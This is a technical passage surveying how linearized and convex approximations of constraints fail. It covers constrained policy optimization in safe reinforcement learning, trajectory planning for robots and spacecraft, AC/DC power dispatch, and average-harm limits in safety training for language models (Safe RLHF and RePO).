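### Where the prediction goes wrong

The first source of error is the use of the old state distribution. In the two-decision task, the surrogate at $(0.2, 0.2)$ is $0.2\,(p_1+p_2) - 0.04$, the same tangent as before. The true crash probability differs from it by $(p_1 - 0.2)(p_2 - 0.2)$. The first factor is the increase in visits to state 2, and the second is the increase in risk on each visit. The surrogate includes each change separately but omits their combined effect. With a trust region of 0.01, this error is at most about 0.005, or 5% of the budget.

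The error can be much larger in long tasks. Suppose a warehouse robot has a 0.1% chance per step of straying onto a walkway, where each step costs 1. The current policy leaves the walkway with probability 0.99 at each step, and its expected cost is 0.10 with a discount factor of 0.99. A new policy never leaves the walkway after entering it. Its average KL divergence from the current policy is only 0.0046, inside a trust region of 0.01, because the current policy is rarely on the walkway. The surrogate predicts a cost of 0.20 because it includes only one extra step per visit, but the true cost is 9.0. With a budget of 1, the update would look safe but exceed the budget by 8. The theorem's bound is far looser and would have allowed an excess of nearly 1,400.

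Curvature adds a second error, because the surrogate is linear in the action probabilities but not in the network's parameters. Suppose an agent takes a risky action with probability 2%, and an update raises the action's score in the softmax formula by 1. By the quadratic estimate, this step just fits in a trust region of 0.01. The tangent gives a new probability of 4.0%, but the true value is 5.3%. The line search can catch this error because it recomputes the action probabilities, but it still uses data from the old policy, so it cannot catch the error in the example of the robot on the walkway.

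Finally, CPO has to estimate everything from samples. In one of the bomb tasks, the limit was 0.2 bombs per run, and each update used 100,000 steps, or about 200 full-length runs. If hits are rare and independent, the standard error of the estimated cost is about 0.03, which is 16% of the limit. Gradients are harder to estimate. Achiam and colleagues found that overestimating the cost gradient led to unsafe steps with the more complex robots, until they gave distant costs less weight in the estimate.

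### Subproblems without a solution

CPO's recovery step deals with updates that cannot meet the linearized limit. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, face the same difficulty with a different approximation, which adds a quadratic term to the tangent:

$$g(\theta_k) + \nabla g(\theta_k)^\top(\theta - \theta_k) + \tau\,\|\theta - \theta_k\|^2 \le 0.$$

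The constant $\tau$ determines how cautious the approximation is. When the constraint $x^2 - 1 \le 0$ is approximated at $x = 0.5$, a $\tau$ of 0.5 allows $x$ up to 1.08, a $\tau$ of 1 allows it up to the true limit of 1, and a $\tau$ of 2 allows it only up to 0.91. A large enough $\tau$ makes the approximation conservative for any smooth constraint, but Yu and colleagues allow any positive value, so their method does not guarantee a conservative approximation.

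The quadratic term can leave the approximate problem without a solution even when the original has one. At $x = 3$ with $\tau = 5$, the approximation of $x^2 - 1$ is $8 + 6(x-3) + 5(x-3)^2$, which never falls below 6.2. The algorithm then looks for the smallest excess it can achieve, which here is at $x = 2.4$. Repeating this gives 1.92, 1.54, 1.23 and then 0.98, which is safe. (The full algorithm also averages its approximations over past iterations and moves only part of the way to each solution, which reduces the effect of sampling noise.)

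Yu and colleagues prove that any policy the algorithm converges to is a stationary point of the original problem, meaning that, to first order, no small change improves the reward without breaking the limit. The proof assumes smooth functions, suitable step sizes and a form of Slater's condition. If the first policy is unsafe, it also assumes that the algorithm cannot get stuck at an unsafe point. An example of getting stuck is a robot that stands midway between two heat sources, where it is too hot. If a small move in either direction makes it hotter, the algorithm can leave it there even though safe ground lies further away.

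A stationary point may not be a global optimum, as with the drone on the wrong side of the mast, and the policies before convergence can still be unsafe, as in the sequence 1.25, 1.025, 1.0003. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not guarantee safety during training. They tested it on a control problem with 15 state variables and 8 controls, starting from an unsafe policy. In the run they plot, it took about 100 iterations to meet the limit. The algorithm took about 600 iterations on average to come within 0.02% of the best value, compared with about 5,500 for a Lagrangian method.

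### Building the budget into the trust region

In CPO, the cost limit has no effect until a step would cross it, so the policy can move directly toward the boundary and overshoot. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, change the shape of the trust region instead. Their method, C-TRPO, adds a barrier term to the KL divergence that penalizes changes in predicted cost more heavily as the remaining margin shrinks. With a logarithmic barrier of weight 1 and a trust region of 0.01, the quadratic approximation limits each step to 14% of the margin. Milosevic and colleagues chose $x \log x$ instead because it performed better. This barrier limits the predicted cost increase to $\sqrt{0.02\,m}$ for a margin of $m$, which is 10% of a margin of 2 but all of a margin of 0.02. C-TRPO therefore relies more on the line search when the policy is close to the budget.

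After a violation, C-TRPO minimizes cost until the cost falls to 80% of the budget, then returns to improving the reward. With infinitely small steps, exact gradients and a sufficiently rich policy class, the policy never leaves the safe set and converges to the best safe policy. For steps of ordinary size, the worst-case bound has the same form as CPO's, with a somewhat smaller $\delta$.

Milosevic and colleagues trained each algorithm on eight simulated tasks, for 10 million steps with each of five random seeds. They measured cost regret, which is the total violation over all training iterations, where iterations under the budget don't offset violations in others. The benchmark's usual budget is 25.

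| Task | Cost regret, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO | Final cost, CPO | Final cost, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 1,324 | 244 | 25.1 | 18.8 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 1,142 | 105 | 23.1 | 20.0 |
| HopperVelocity | 3,568 | 1,056 | 25.7 | 20.4 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 117 | 186 | 16.2 | 12.2 |
| RacecarCircle | 2,247 | 1,466 | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| PointGoal | 2,532 | 2,460 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| PointPush | 2,701 | 2,626 | 28.9 | 27.1 |
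| CarButton | 6,067 | 6,300 | 33.5 | 36.8 |

C-TRPO and CPO earned similar returns. C-TRPO cut the regret by 70% to 91% on three of the four speed-limit tasks. On the last three navigation tasks, it made almost no difference, and both methods ended over budget. The improvement does not come only from the 80% rule, because C-TRPO without the rule still had less regret than CPO with it.

Cost regret combines all sources of error, so it does not show how much of the excess comes from linearization. In a further test, Milosevic and colleagues isolated the effect of estimation error by adding noise to the cost estimates on AntVelocity, and regret rose with the amount of noise.

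PCPO, an older variant, takes the reward step first and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the linearized limit. Its regret on AntVelocity was 251, about as low as C-TRPO's, but its return was 1,710, compared with about 3,100 for the other two.

### A budget of zero

When the budget is zero, a policy with any chance of causing harm is over budget, so CPO spends much of its time on recovery steps, which ignore the reward. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows that this can permanently keep an agent from learning the best policy. In the paper's example, the agent earns its reward by going to a state where one action is safe and another is harmful. The best policy goes there and takes the safe action. But as long as the agent sometimes takes the harmful action, going there more often raises the cost, so CPO never raises the probability of going there above its initial value.

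Wagner and colleagues' method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible in the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. Such a step always exists, so there is no separate recovery phase. In practice, the algorithm computes one step that most reduces the cost and another that most improves the reward, then takes a weighted average of the two. Suppose the first would reduce the cost by 2 and the second would raise it by 1. With a required fraction of 0.75, the combined step must reduce the cost by 1.5, which takes a weight of 5/6 on the first step. For finite problems with exact updates, they prove that the cost converges to the lowest achievable value and the reward to the best one possible at that cost.

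They compared the method with ten others on seven tasks, with a cost limit of 0 and 20 million training steps. These are some of the results, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Reward, SB-TRPO | Reward, CPO | Mean cost, SB-TRPO | Mean cost, CPO | Runs without a violation, SB-TRPO | Runs without a violation, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 99% | 99% |
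| Swimmer Velocity | 49 | −3.8 | 0.87 | 0.016 | 98% | 99% |
| Car Push | 0.53 | −1.4 | 14 | 4.2 | 71% | 93% |
| Point Goal | 2.4 | −1.5 | 18 | 9.3 | 68% | 86% |
| Car Goal | 2.1 | −0.89 | 18 | 13 | 66% | 82% |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO earned far more reward than CPO and was no less safe. On the last three tasks, it earned a positive reward but had two to four times as many unsafe runs. C-TRPO behaved much like CPO on those tasks, with negative rewards and violations in 11% or 12% of runs. No method came close to zero cost there. Wagner and colleagues assume training happens in simulation and do not try to prevent violations during it. They recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

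### Using the tangent to correct violations

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use the tangent for a different purpose. CSPO is a primal-dual method, but when the policy is over budget it adds a correction based on the distance back to safety. According to the tangent, the shortest step back has length

$$\frac{g(\theta_k)}{\|\nabla g(\theta_k)\|}.$$

Linearizing the constraint gives an estimated distance to the safe region, equal to the constraint's excess divided by the length of its gradient. For $x^2 - 1$ at 1.25, this distance is $0.5625/2.5 = 0.225$, and moving that far leads to 1.025, which is still slightly unsafe. If the excess is 10, the distance is 2 where the gradient has length 5 and only 0.2 where it has length 50. A correction that ignores the gradient would tend to be too weak in the first case and too strong in the second. CSPO uses the squared distance as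 a penalty, which doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem because it is zero for safe policies.

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO and 11 other methods on nine tasks with a budget of 25. CSPO's average cost over the last 100 training epochs was within budget on all nine. The two trust-region methods had more trouble on the navigation tasks.

| Task | Return, CPO | Return, C-TRPO | Return, CSPO | Cost, CPO | Cost, C-TRPO | Cost, CSPO |
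|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.7 | 23.1 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 7.0 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 | 19.3 | 23.8 | 26.9 | 24.8 | 23.7 |

These are average costs, so they are a poor guide to the worst runs, as the tail measurements described earlier showed. C-TRPO's cost on PointGoal is 24.8 here but 29.6 in the C-TRPO paper, so differences of a few units between methods may partly come from code and settings. Belouadah and colleagues also set the strength of CSPO's correction separately for navigation and locomotion. Setting it automatically controlled costs about as well but did not consistently increase reward.

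CSPO still went over budget during training, averaging from 13 violations per run on Hopper to 123 on Ant. It took 2 to 8 epochs of 20,000 steps on average to return to safety, depending on the task, while PPO-Lagrangian took 5 to 26. APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty that does not depend on the gradient's length, recovered faster than CSPO on three of the five locomotion tasks. The published recovery times do not include CPO or C-TRPO, so they don't show whether CSPO returns to safety faster than these trust-region methods.

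## Convexified physical constraints in motion planning and power dispatch

Some constraints describe physical facts, such as the shape of an obstacle, the lowest thrust an engine can sustain or the laws of electric current. Convexifying such a constraint changes which motions or settings count as possible, so the optimal plan may be one the real system cannot carry out.

### Obstacles described by averages

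Gramlich, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On moment relaxations for linear state feedback controller synthesis*, plan for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state $x$ and input $u$, plus noise. Instead of choosing a trajectory, they choose a matrix of moments for each time step, which holds the averages of $x$ and $u$ and of all products of their components. Staying at least a distance $r$ from an obstacle centred at $c$ is a nonconvex requirement on the position. But the average squared distance is linear in the moments:

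$$\mathbb{E}\|x-c\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - 2c^\top \mathbb{E}[x] + \|c\|^2 \ \ge\ r^2.$$

The dynamics also become linear equations, and the only other condition, that the matrix be positive semidefinite, is convex. Gramlich and colleagues prove that every sequence of moments that meets these conditions can be produced by some policy. The convex problem therefore loses nothing if the constraint only has to hold on average, but an obstacle has to be avoided on every run.

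In one of their tests, a robot in the plane starts 10 units from its target, with an obstacle of radius 1 exactly halfway. The planner required a distance of 1.1, to leave a margin. Seven of the ten simulated trajectories went through the obstacle. The reason is that the average squared distance has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-c\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[x]-c\|^2 + \text{total variance of } x.$$

The average route can go through the centre of the obstacle if the total variance there is at least $1.1^2 = 1.21$. If this spread is sideways and follows a normal distribution, about 64% of trajectories are inside the obstacle at that moment. A robot that passed 1.1 units to the left or right with equal probability would always be outside, but it would have the same mean and variance, so those two moments can't be used to distinguish the two robots.

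A simple test shows whether the relaxation was exact. The policy that Gramlich and colleagues recover has the form $u = Kz + v$, where $z$ is the state with a 1 added and $v$ is random noise. The variance of the noise is the part of the input's second moments that the state does not explain:

$$\Sigma^v = \mathbb{E}[uu^\top] - K\,\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]\,K^\top.$$

If $\Sigma^v$ is zero at every step, the policy is deterministic. The robot in the test also has a fixed starting point and no other source of noise, so every run follows the same trajectory and the average distance is the actual distance. That trajectory is safe, so the relaxation is exact. With random disturbances, a zero $\Sigma^v$ would not be enough, because the position would still vary between runs and its variance would still count as distance.

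When all the quadratic costs and constraints are convex, the optimal policy is deterministic. A keep-out constraint is not convex, so the planner has to solve the problem to find out whether the policy is deterministic. In another test, two obstacles partly blocked the direct line from opposite sides, and the ten trajectories were almost identical. Moving the central obstacle slightly sideways also made the solution deterministic. With the obstacle in the centre, the routes to the left and right have the same cost, so a mixture of them is also optimal, and the shift breaks the tie. This suggests that the relaxed problem gave the right optimal cost even in the symmetric case and only its policy was unusable. Gramlich and colleagues recommend using such solutions as starting points for other solvers when the constraint is hard.

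### An engine that cannot throttle down

A rocket engine shuts down if its thrust falls too low, so the allowed thrust vectors form a shell with a hole in the middle. Lossless convexification fills the hole in a way that often leaves the optimum unchanged. Luo, Echigo and Açıkmeşe (2024), in *Revisiting Lossless Convexification*, examine when it does. The method adds a slack variable $\sigma$ and replaces

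$$\rho_{\min} \le \|u\| \le \rho_{\max} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \|u\| \le \sigma,\quad \rho_{\min} \le \sigma \le \rho_{\max}.$$

The objective penalizes $\sigma$ instead of the actual thrust, and the allowed pairs $(u,\sigma)$ form a convex set. This is an outer relaxation because it lets the engine switch off as long as $\sigma$ is at least the minimum thrust. The solution satisfies the original limits wherever $\|u\| = \sigma$.

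The optimum usually has $\|u\| = \sigma$, because the cost counts $\sigma$ even when the thrust is smaller. Let $\eta_i$ be the multipliers on the equations of motion at step $i$, which measure how a small change in the next state affects the total cost. The optimal $u_i$ minimizes $\eta_i^\top B u_i$ over the ball $\|u_i\| \le \sigma_i$, where the matrix $B$ translates thrust into a change of state. A nonzero linear function on a ball is smallest at the surface, so the thrust can fall short of $\sigma_i$ only at a step where $B^\top\eta_i = 0$, meaning that a small push in any direction would not change the cost.

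In continuous time, under mild conditions, the thrust limits hold at almost every moment. A computer has to divide the flight into steps, and the solution can violate the limits at steps where $B^\top\eta_i = 0$. Luo and colleagues prove that, after an arbitrarily small random change to the dynamics, at most $n_x - 1$ steps violate the limits, where $n_x$ is the number of state variables. The multipliers at all steps follow from the last one, $\eta_N$, so each violation imposes a linear condition on $\eta_N$. The change to the dynamics makes these conditions independent, so $n_x$ violations would force $\eta_N$ to be zero. In an artificial example with three state variables, three steps violated the limits, and changing one entry of the dynamics by $10^{-7}$ reduced this to two.

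The theorem assumes linear dynamics that the input can fully control, Slater's condition and a nonzero $\eta_N$. *Discrete lossless convexification for pointing constraints* (2025) adds a limit on the direction of thrust. The bound then rises to $2n_x - 2$ for motion in a plane, and there is no finite bound in three dimensions, although only a few steps violated the limit in practice.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a 1,000 kg spacecraft descending from 5,000 to 100 metres above the Moon in 60 seconds. With six state variables, the theorem allows up to five violations. Plans with 10 and 50 steps each had one, and a plan with 30 steps had none. The planner can raise the thrust to the minimum at a step with a violation. The spacecraft then misses its planned final state, but the error shrinks as the steps get shorter.

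When the same descent took 200 seconds, the relaxed plan kept the engine below its minimum thrust at every step. The spacecraft has to lose 45 m/s of downward speed while lunar gravity pulls it down at 1.62 m/s². Over 60 seconds, the engine must supply an average upward acceleration of 2.37 m/s², which is above its minimum of 2.25 m/s². Over 200 seconds, it must supply only 1.85 m/s², which is below the minimum. In this case $\eta_N$ is zero and the theorem does not apply. Luo and colleagues therefore hold the engine at minimum thrust for the first part of the flight and use the relaxation for the rest. A bisection search put the switch at 98.4 seconds, and one violation remained.

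### Safe at the samples, unsafe between them

Linearized keep-out zones are conservative, but motion planners usually impose them only at a finite number of sample times. Suppose a drone must stay outside a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and its plan puts it at $(-0.8, 0.7)$ at one sample and $(0.8, 0.7)$ at the next. Both points are 1.06 from the centre and satisfy the linearized constraint. If the drone flies straight between them, 89% of its path is inside the disc, and at the midpoint, $(0, 0.7)$, it is only 0.7 from the centre.

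If the vehicle flies straight between samples at most $h$ apart, the planner can prevent this by enlarging the radius from $R$ to $\sqrt{R^2 + h^2/4}$. With samples 1.6 apart, as here, the radius grows from 1 to 1.28, which rules out many safe routes. With samples 0.4 apart, it grows only to 1.02.

Elango, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction*, add up violations over the whole flight instead. For a constraint $g \le 0$, they add a variable $y$ to the state, with

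$$\dot y(t) = \max(0,\ g(t))^2,$$

and require $y$ to be the same at the end as at the start. Since $y$ can never fall, this is possible only if the violation is zero at almost every moment. They compared this method with one that imposes the limits only at the samples, using the same number of samples.

| Task | Cost, limits at samples only | Cost, limits at all times |
|---|---|---|
| Flight past fixed obstacles | 5.06 | 47.91 |
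| Rocket landing, including rotation | 170.1 kg | 180.5 kg |
| Rocket landing with lossless convexification | 351 kg | 352.4 kg |

The plans in the middle column have lower objective values because they break the limits between samples. In the obstacle task, the vehicle's acceleration fell below its lower limit between samples. In the last task, the planner held the thrust per kilogram constant between samples, so the thrust fell below the engine's minimum as the rocket burned fuel. With moving obstacles, checking the limits only at the samples gave no physically meaningful plan.

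*Six-Degree-of-Freedom Aircraft Landing Trajectory Planning with Runway Alignment* (2024) shows the same effect in a landing path that satisfies every limit at the samples but severely exceeds the roll limit between the first two. The method in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) also adds up violations over time, and its test vehicle stayed clear of two forbidden rectangles throughout a seven-second flight.

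Requiring the accumulated violation to be exactly zero leaves no margin, which causes the same kind of problem as a safety budget of zero. Elango and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. In practice, a tolerance near $10^{-4}$ kept the actual violation below 1%.

### Slacks that stay positive

Because a linearized problem may have no solution, motion planners let the algorithm violate constraints by a slack amount and penalize the slack in the objective. If the slack is still positive when the algorithm stops, the final plan is unsafe.

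Whether a penalty keeps the drone safe depends on its form as well as its weight. The drone must stay at least a metre east of a mast, but its target is only half a metre east of it, so every metre of violation brings the drone a metre closer to its target. If the penalty is $w$ per metre, the best position is the safe one when $w$ is above 1, and the target itself when $w$ is below 1. If the penalty is $w/2$ times the square of the violation, the best position is always too close to the mast. With $w = 10$ it is 10 centimetres too close, and a larger $w$ reduces the violation but never eliminates it.

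For convex problems that satisfy a strong form of Slater's condition, Elango and colleagues show that a linear penalty is exact once its weight exceeds the largest multiplier, which is 1 for the drone. The tolerance on accumulated violations is also necessary here. The accumulated violation is a sum of squares, so a linear penalty on all of it would act like the squared penalty and leave some violation.

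For nonconvex problems the guarantee is weaker. The algorithm converges to a stationary point of the penalized problem, which is a stationary point of the original problem only if it is feasible. Elango and colleagues raise the penalty weight by factors of ten, but that does not help if the algorithm is stuck where no small change reduces the constraint violation, as with the robot between two heat sources. Planners therefore have to check the slacks at the end, even if the algorithm has converged.

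### A spacecraft with an unreliable engine

Shrivastava and Oguri (2026), in *MASTO*, combine most of these techniques. They plan transfers between orbits near the Moon for a spacecraft whose engine cuts out at random times. Like Gramlich and colleagues, they optimize moments. If $S$ holds the second moments of the state, $Y$ those of the input and $U$ those between the two, a policy without added noise satisfies $Y = US^{-1}U^\top$. This equation is nonconvex, so they relax it to

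$$Y \succeq US^{-1}U^\top,$$

which allows extra randomness in the input. The relaxation is lossless in each convex subproblem because the objective, an estimate of fuel use, strictly increases with $Y$.

The objective for the robot with the central obstacle also penalized input, but the robot still randomized because variance counted as distance from the obstacle. Shrivastava and Oguri avoid this by linearizing the keep-out zone around the Moon. The average position must then clear the tangent by a multiple of the standard deviation, so more spread requires more clearance.

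Several approximations remain. The constraint treats the position as normally distributed, which is wrong when the engine can fail. The algorithm adds penalized slacks to the average dynamics and the chance constraints, and restricts each update to a trust region. Shrivastava and Oguri acknowledge that their method does not inherit the convergence guarantees of the algorithm it builds on, because its subproblems ignore second-order effects on the spread.

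The plan also enforces the clearance only at its sample times. The harder of the two transfers takes 57.4 days and has 201 samples, about one every seven hours, even though it includes a close flyby of the Moon. Each sample is allowed a 0.01% chance of violating the clearance, so by the union bound, up to about 2% of flights could violate it at one or more samples.

Shrivastava and Oguri simulated 250 flights for each transfer and compared their method with a controller whose design ignored engine failures.

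| | Easier transfer | Harder transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that diverged, MASTO | 0 | 1 |
| Flights that diverged, comparison controller | 133 | 143 |
| Extra fuel budget compared with a plan for a perfect engine | 19% | 32% |

The fuel budget is the velocity change that covers 99% of flights. The improvement in reliability is large, but the evidence about lunar clearance is more limited. All 250 flights of the easier transfer stayed clear of the Moon, which only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. On the harder transfer, the spread in the final position was 106 km, slightly over the plan's 100 km limit.

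### Power dispatch

Grid operators decide how much each power station generates. The equations for alternating current (AC) are nonlinear in the voltages, so electricity markets use a linear approximation called DC optimal power flow. It ignores line losses, reactive power (which flows back and forth without delivering net energy) and differences in voltage magnitude.

*Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (Baker, 2019) proves that no dispatch satisfies both the DC and AC models if any power flows. In the DC model, total generation equals demand, but in a real grid it must also cover line losses. If demand is 1,000 megawatts and the lines lose about 20, every DC dispatch adds up to 1,000 megawatts, while every workable one adds up to about 1,020. The linearized feasible set therefore has no point in common with the true one, so it is neither an outer relaxation nor a conservative approximation.

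Baker also argues that correcting the total for losses is not enough, because the DC model's voltages still violate the AC equations. The proof is less convincing, because it treats all the conductance terms at a point in the grid as positive, when they have mixed signs and nearly cancel.

Operators repair the dispatch before using it. They run an AC calculation on the market's solution to find the voltages and reactive power, with one generator covering the losses. According to *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses for DC-based Optimal Power Flow* (2021), if the calculation finds no feasible state, operators override some of the market's decisions by hand, usually at a higher cost. *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* (2025) lists other remedies that US operators use, such as switching lines, adjusting transformers, moving power between regions and re-solving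 the DC problem with tighter limits.

In *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, Johnson and Shin (2026) estimate the minimum cost of such repairs. For each approximate solution, they look for the smallest set of generators that must change their output, then for the cheapest feasible dispatch that changes only those generators. The table gives averages over a standard collection of test grids.

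| Method | Share of capacity in adjusted generators | Cost increase |
|---|---|---|
| DC approximation | 15.6% | 1.10% |
| Second-order cone relaxation | 17.2% | 0.68% |
| Quadratic convex relaxation | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| AC equations, solved loosely | 6.1% | 0.42% |

The two convex relaxations are outer relaxations of the AC equations. They account for losses and reactive power, which may be why their repairs cost less even though more capacity must change. A generator's full capacity is counted however small its change, so even a slightly inaccurate solution of the true equations requires adjustments to 6.1% of capacity. These figures are estimates because the search for the smallest set is heuristic and the solver finds only local optima. Actual repairs may cost more because operators cannot adjust voltages and reactive power as freely as the calculation assumes.

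Johnson and Shin conclude that markets should use the AC equations directly. A graphics processor can now solve them for a grid with 78,484 connection points in about 16 seconds, if the operator has already decided which power stations are running. Choosing the power stations and solving the AC equations together is still an open problem.

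## Average-harm constraints in language model training

A language model is also a policy. The state is a prompt, the action is a complete response, and the run ends after one step. Researchers who train language models under a safety constraint often want a limit on every response but settle for a limit on the average, as robot designers do. For language models, however, the cost is a learned score, which can be negative, and the policy is a neural network with billions of weights.

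### The Safe RLHF problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and for harm, and label each one safe or unsafe. One learned model gives a reward $R(x,y)$ for how helpful response $y$ is to prompt $x$, and another gives a cost $C(x,y)$ for how harmful it is. The safety labels set the zero point of the cost, so a positive cost means unsafe and a negative one means safe.

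Their stated goal is to maximize the average reward with a limit on every response:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \ \text{ for all prompts } x \text{ and responses } y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x).$$

Dai and colleagues considered this limit too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where the average is over prompts and responses, and $d$ is an adjustable margin. They solved the new problem with a Lagrange multiplier, updating it alongside the language model.

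The researchers applied the method three times in a row to Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The average limit did not require such a large improvement, and the new prompts and labels in each round probably contributed to it.

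### Convex over responses, not over weights

Most versions of the problem also penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models' response distributions. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the problem is then convex over all response distributions, because average scores are linear in the response probabilities and the KL divergence is convex.

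A complete response is a single decision, so the response probabilities play the role of the occupancy measure. Averaging two models' response probabilities for every prompt gives a model whose average harm is exactly the average of theirs, but this does not hold if we average their probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) instead. For example, if a response is harmful only when it contains two risky tokens in a row, this is the two-decision task again, where the midpoint of two safe policies was unsafe. Averaging the networks' weights is even further from averaging response probabilities, and the problem is not convex in the weights.

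Over distributions, the duality gap is zero if Slater's condition holds. The KL penalty also removes the ties between policies that made the fast/slow example difficult. Each multiplier $\lambda$ has a unique best distribution:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

At the optimal multiplier, this distribution is the best one that meets the limit, but it can be very sensitive to errors in the multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with one prompt, two responses and $\beta$ set to 0.05. The risky response earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, and the model may give the risky one at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it 30% of the time, which is optimal, and the optimal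 multiplier is 1. With a multiplier of 0.9, the best distribution gives the risky response 76% of the time, and with 1.1 it gives it 5% of the time.

This may help explain why Dai and colleagues found that none of the seven fixed cost weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100, did as well as the adjustable multiplier. In theory, the right fixed weight would have matched the multiplier, but seven widely spaced values could easily miss that weight.

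### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of how a limit on average harm can allow an unsafe answer. A model answers two prompts, and the answers have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, although its second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". Here too, the limit on average harm is an outer relaxation of the limit on every response.

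Offsetting is a bigger problem here than in the earlier examples. A limit on the average also limits how often large violations occur when costs are never negative, but not when scores can be negative. One answer at −10 offsets two at 5, or a hundred at 0.1, so a model can pass with 99% of its answers unsafe. Requiring a margin $d$ helps only a little, because if no score is below $-M$, the share of unsafe answers can still be almost $1 - d/M$, which is 75% for a margin of 5 and a lowest score of −20.

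Whether a model passes also depends on the mix of prompts. A model with one answer scored −10 for harm and two scored 5 has an average of 0 and passes. A third answer scored 5 raises the average to 1.25, and the model fails. Adding another harmless prompt with an answer scored −10 lowers the average to −1, so the model passes again even though its other answers haven't changed.

Alpaca-7B shows the same effect. Its average cost on Peng and colleagues' test prompts was 6.24, well over the limit. But Peng and colleagues also assembled a set of training prompts on which its average cost was below zero, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. When they trained it on this set with Safe RLHF, the constraint had little effect because the model already met the average limit. Near the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe, compared with only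 a few under Peng and colleagues' own method.

### A limit on every response

That method, RePO, sets negative scores to zero before averaging, which they call rectification:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\ C(x,y))] = 0.$$

Rectification changes the scores −10 and 5 to 0 and 5, so their average is 2.5 and the model fails. Because rectified costs are never negative, a zero budget for their average is equivalent to a limit on every response. However, Slater's condition fails because the average cannot be below zero. RePO therefore replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a penalty weight that never decreases during training, up to a cap. Each update improves helpfulness on all responses in the batch and reduces the cost only on the unsafe ones.

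Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other. The training prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Dai and colleagues released.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
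| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's Llama model met the average limit with almost 7 points to spare, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe. RePO had the highest share of safe responses for both starting models and did not reduce helpfulness. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the Alpaca baselines were other groups' published models, and on Llama the language model's learning rate was 2.5 times as high for RePO as for Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged a different mix of prompts, so the gap between the last two columns doesn't measure the cost model's errors.

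RePO still leaves 4% to 9% of responses unsafe by its own measure. One reason is that the penalty is finite, with its weight capped at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama. At a weight of 15, a response that is 0.1 over the limit loses only 1.5 points, which extra helpfulness can offset. The implementation also rescales both scores, which changes how much extra helpfulness is needed but keeps the amount finite. Removing the cap would not solve the problem, because a language model gives every possible string of tokens a nonzero probability. Unless designers filter its output, it always has some chance of producing an unsafe response, so the penalty weight would keep growing.

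The constraint also covers only the prompts in the dataset, so it places no limit on answers to new kinds of questions or to disguised versions of the old ones.

The harm score comes from a learned model. Across the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models agreed with the crowdworkers' safety labels on 85% to 96% of test responses. If the cost model gives a harmful response a negative score, RePO treats it as safe and trains only for helpfulness.

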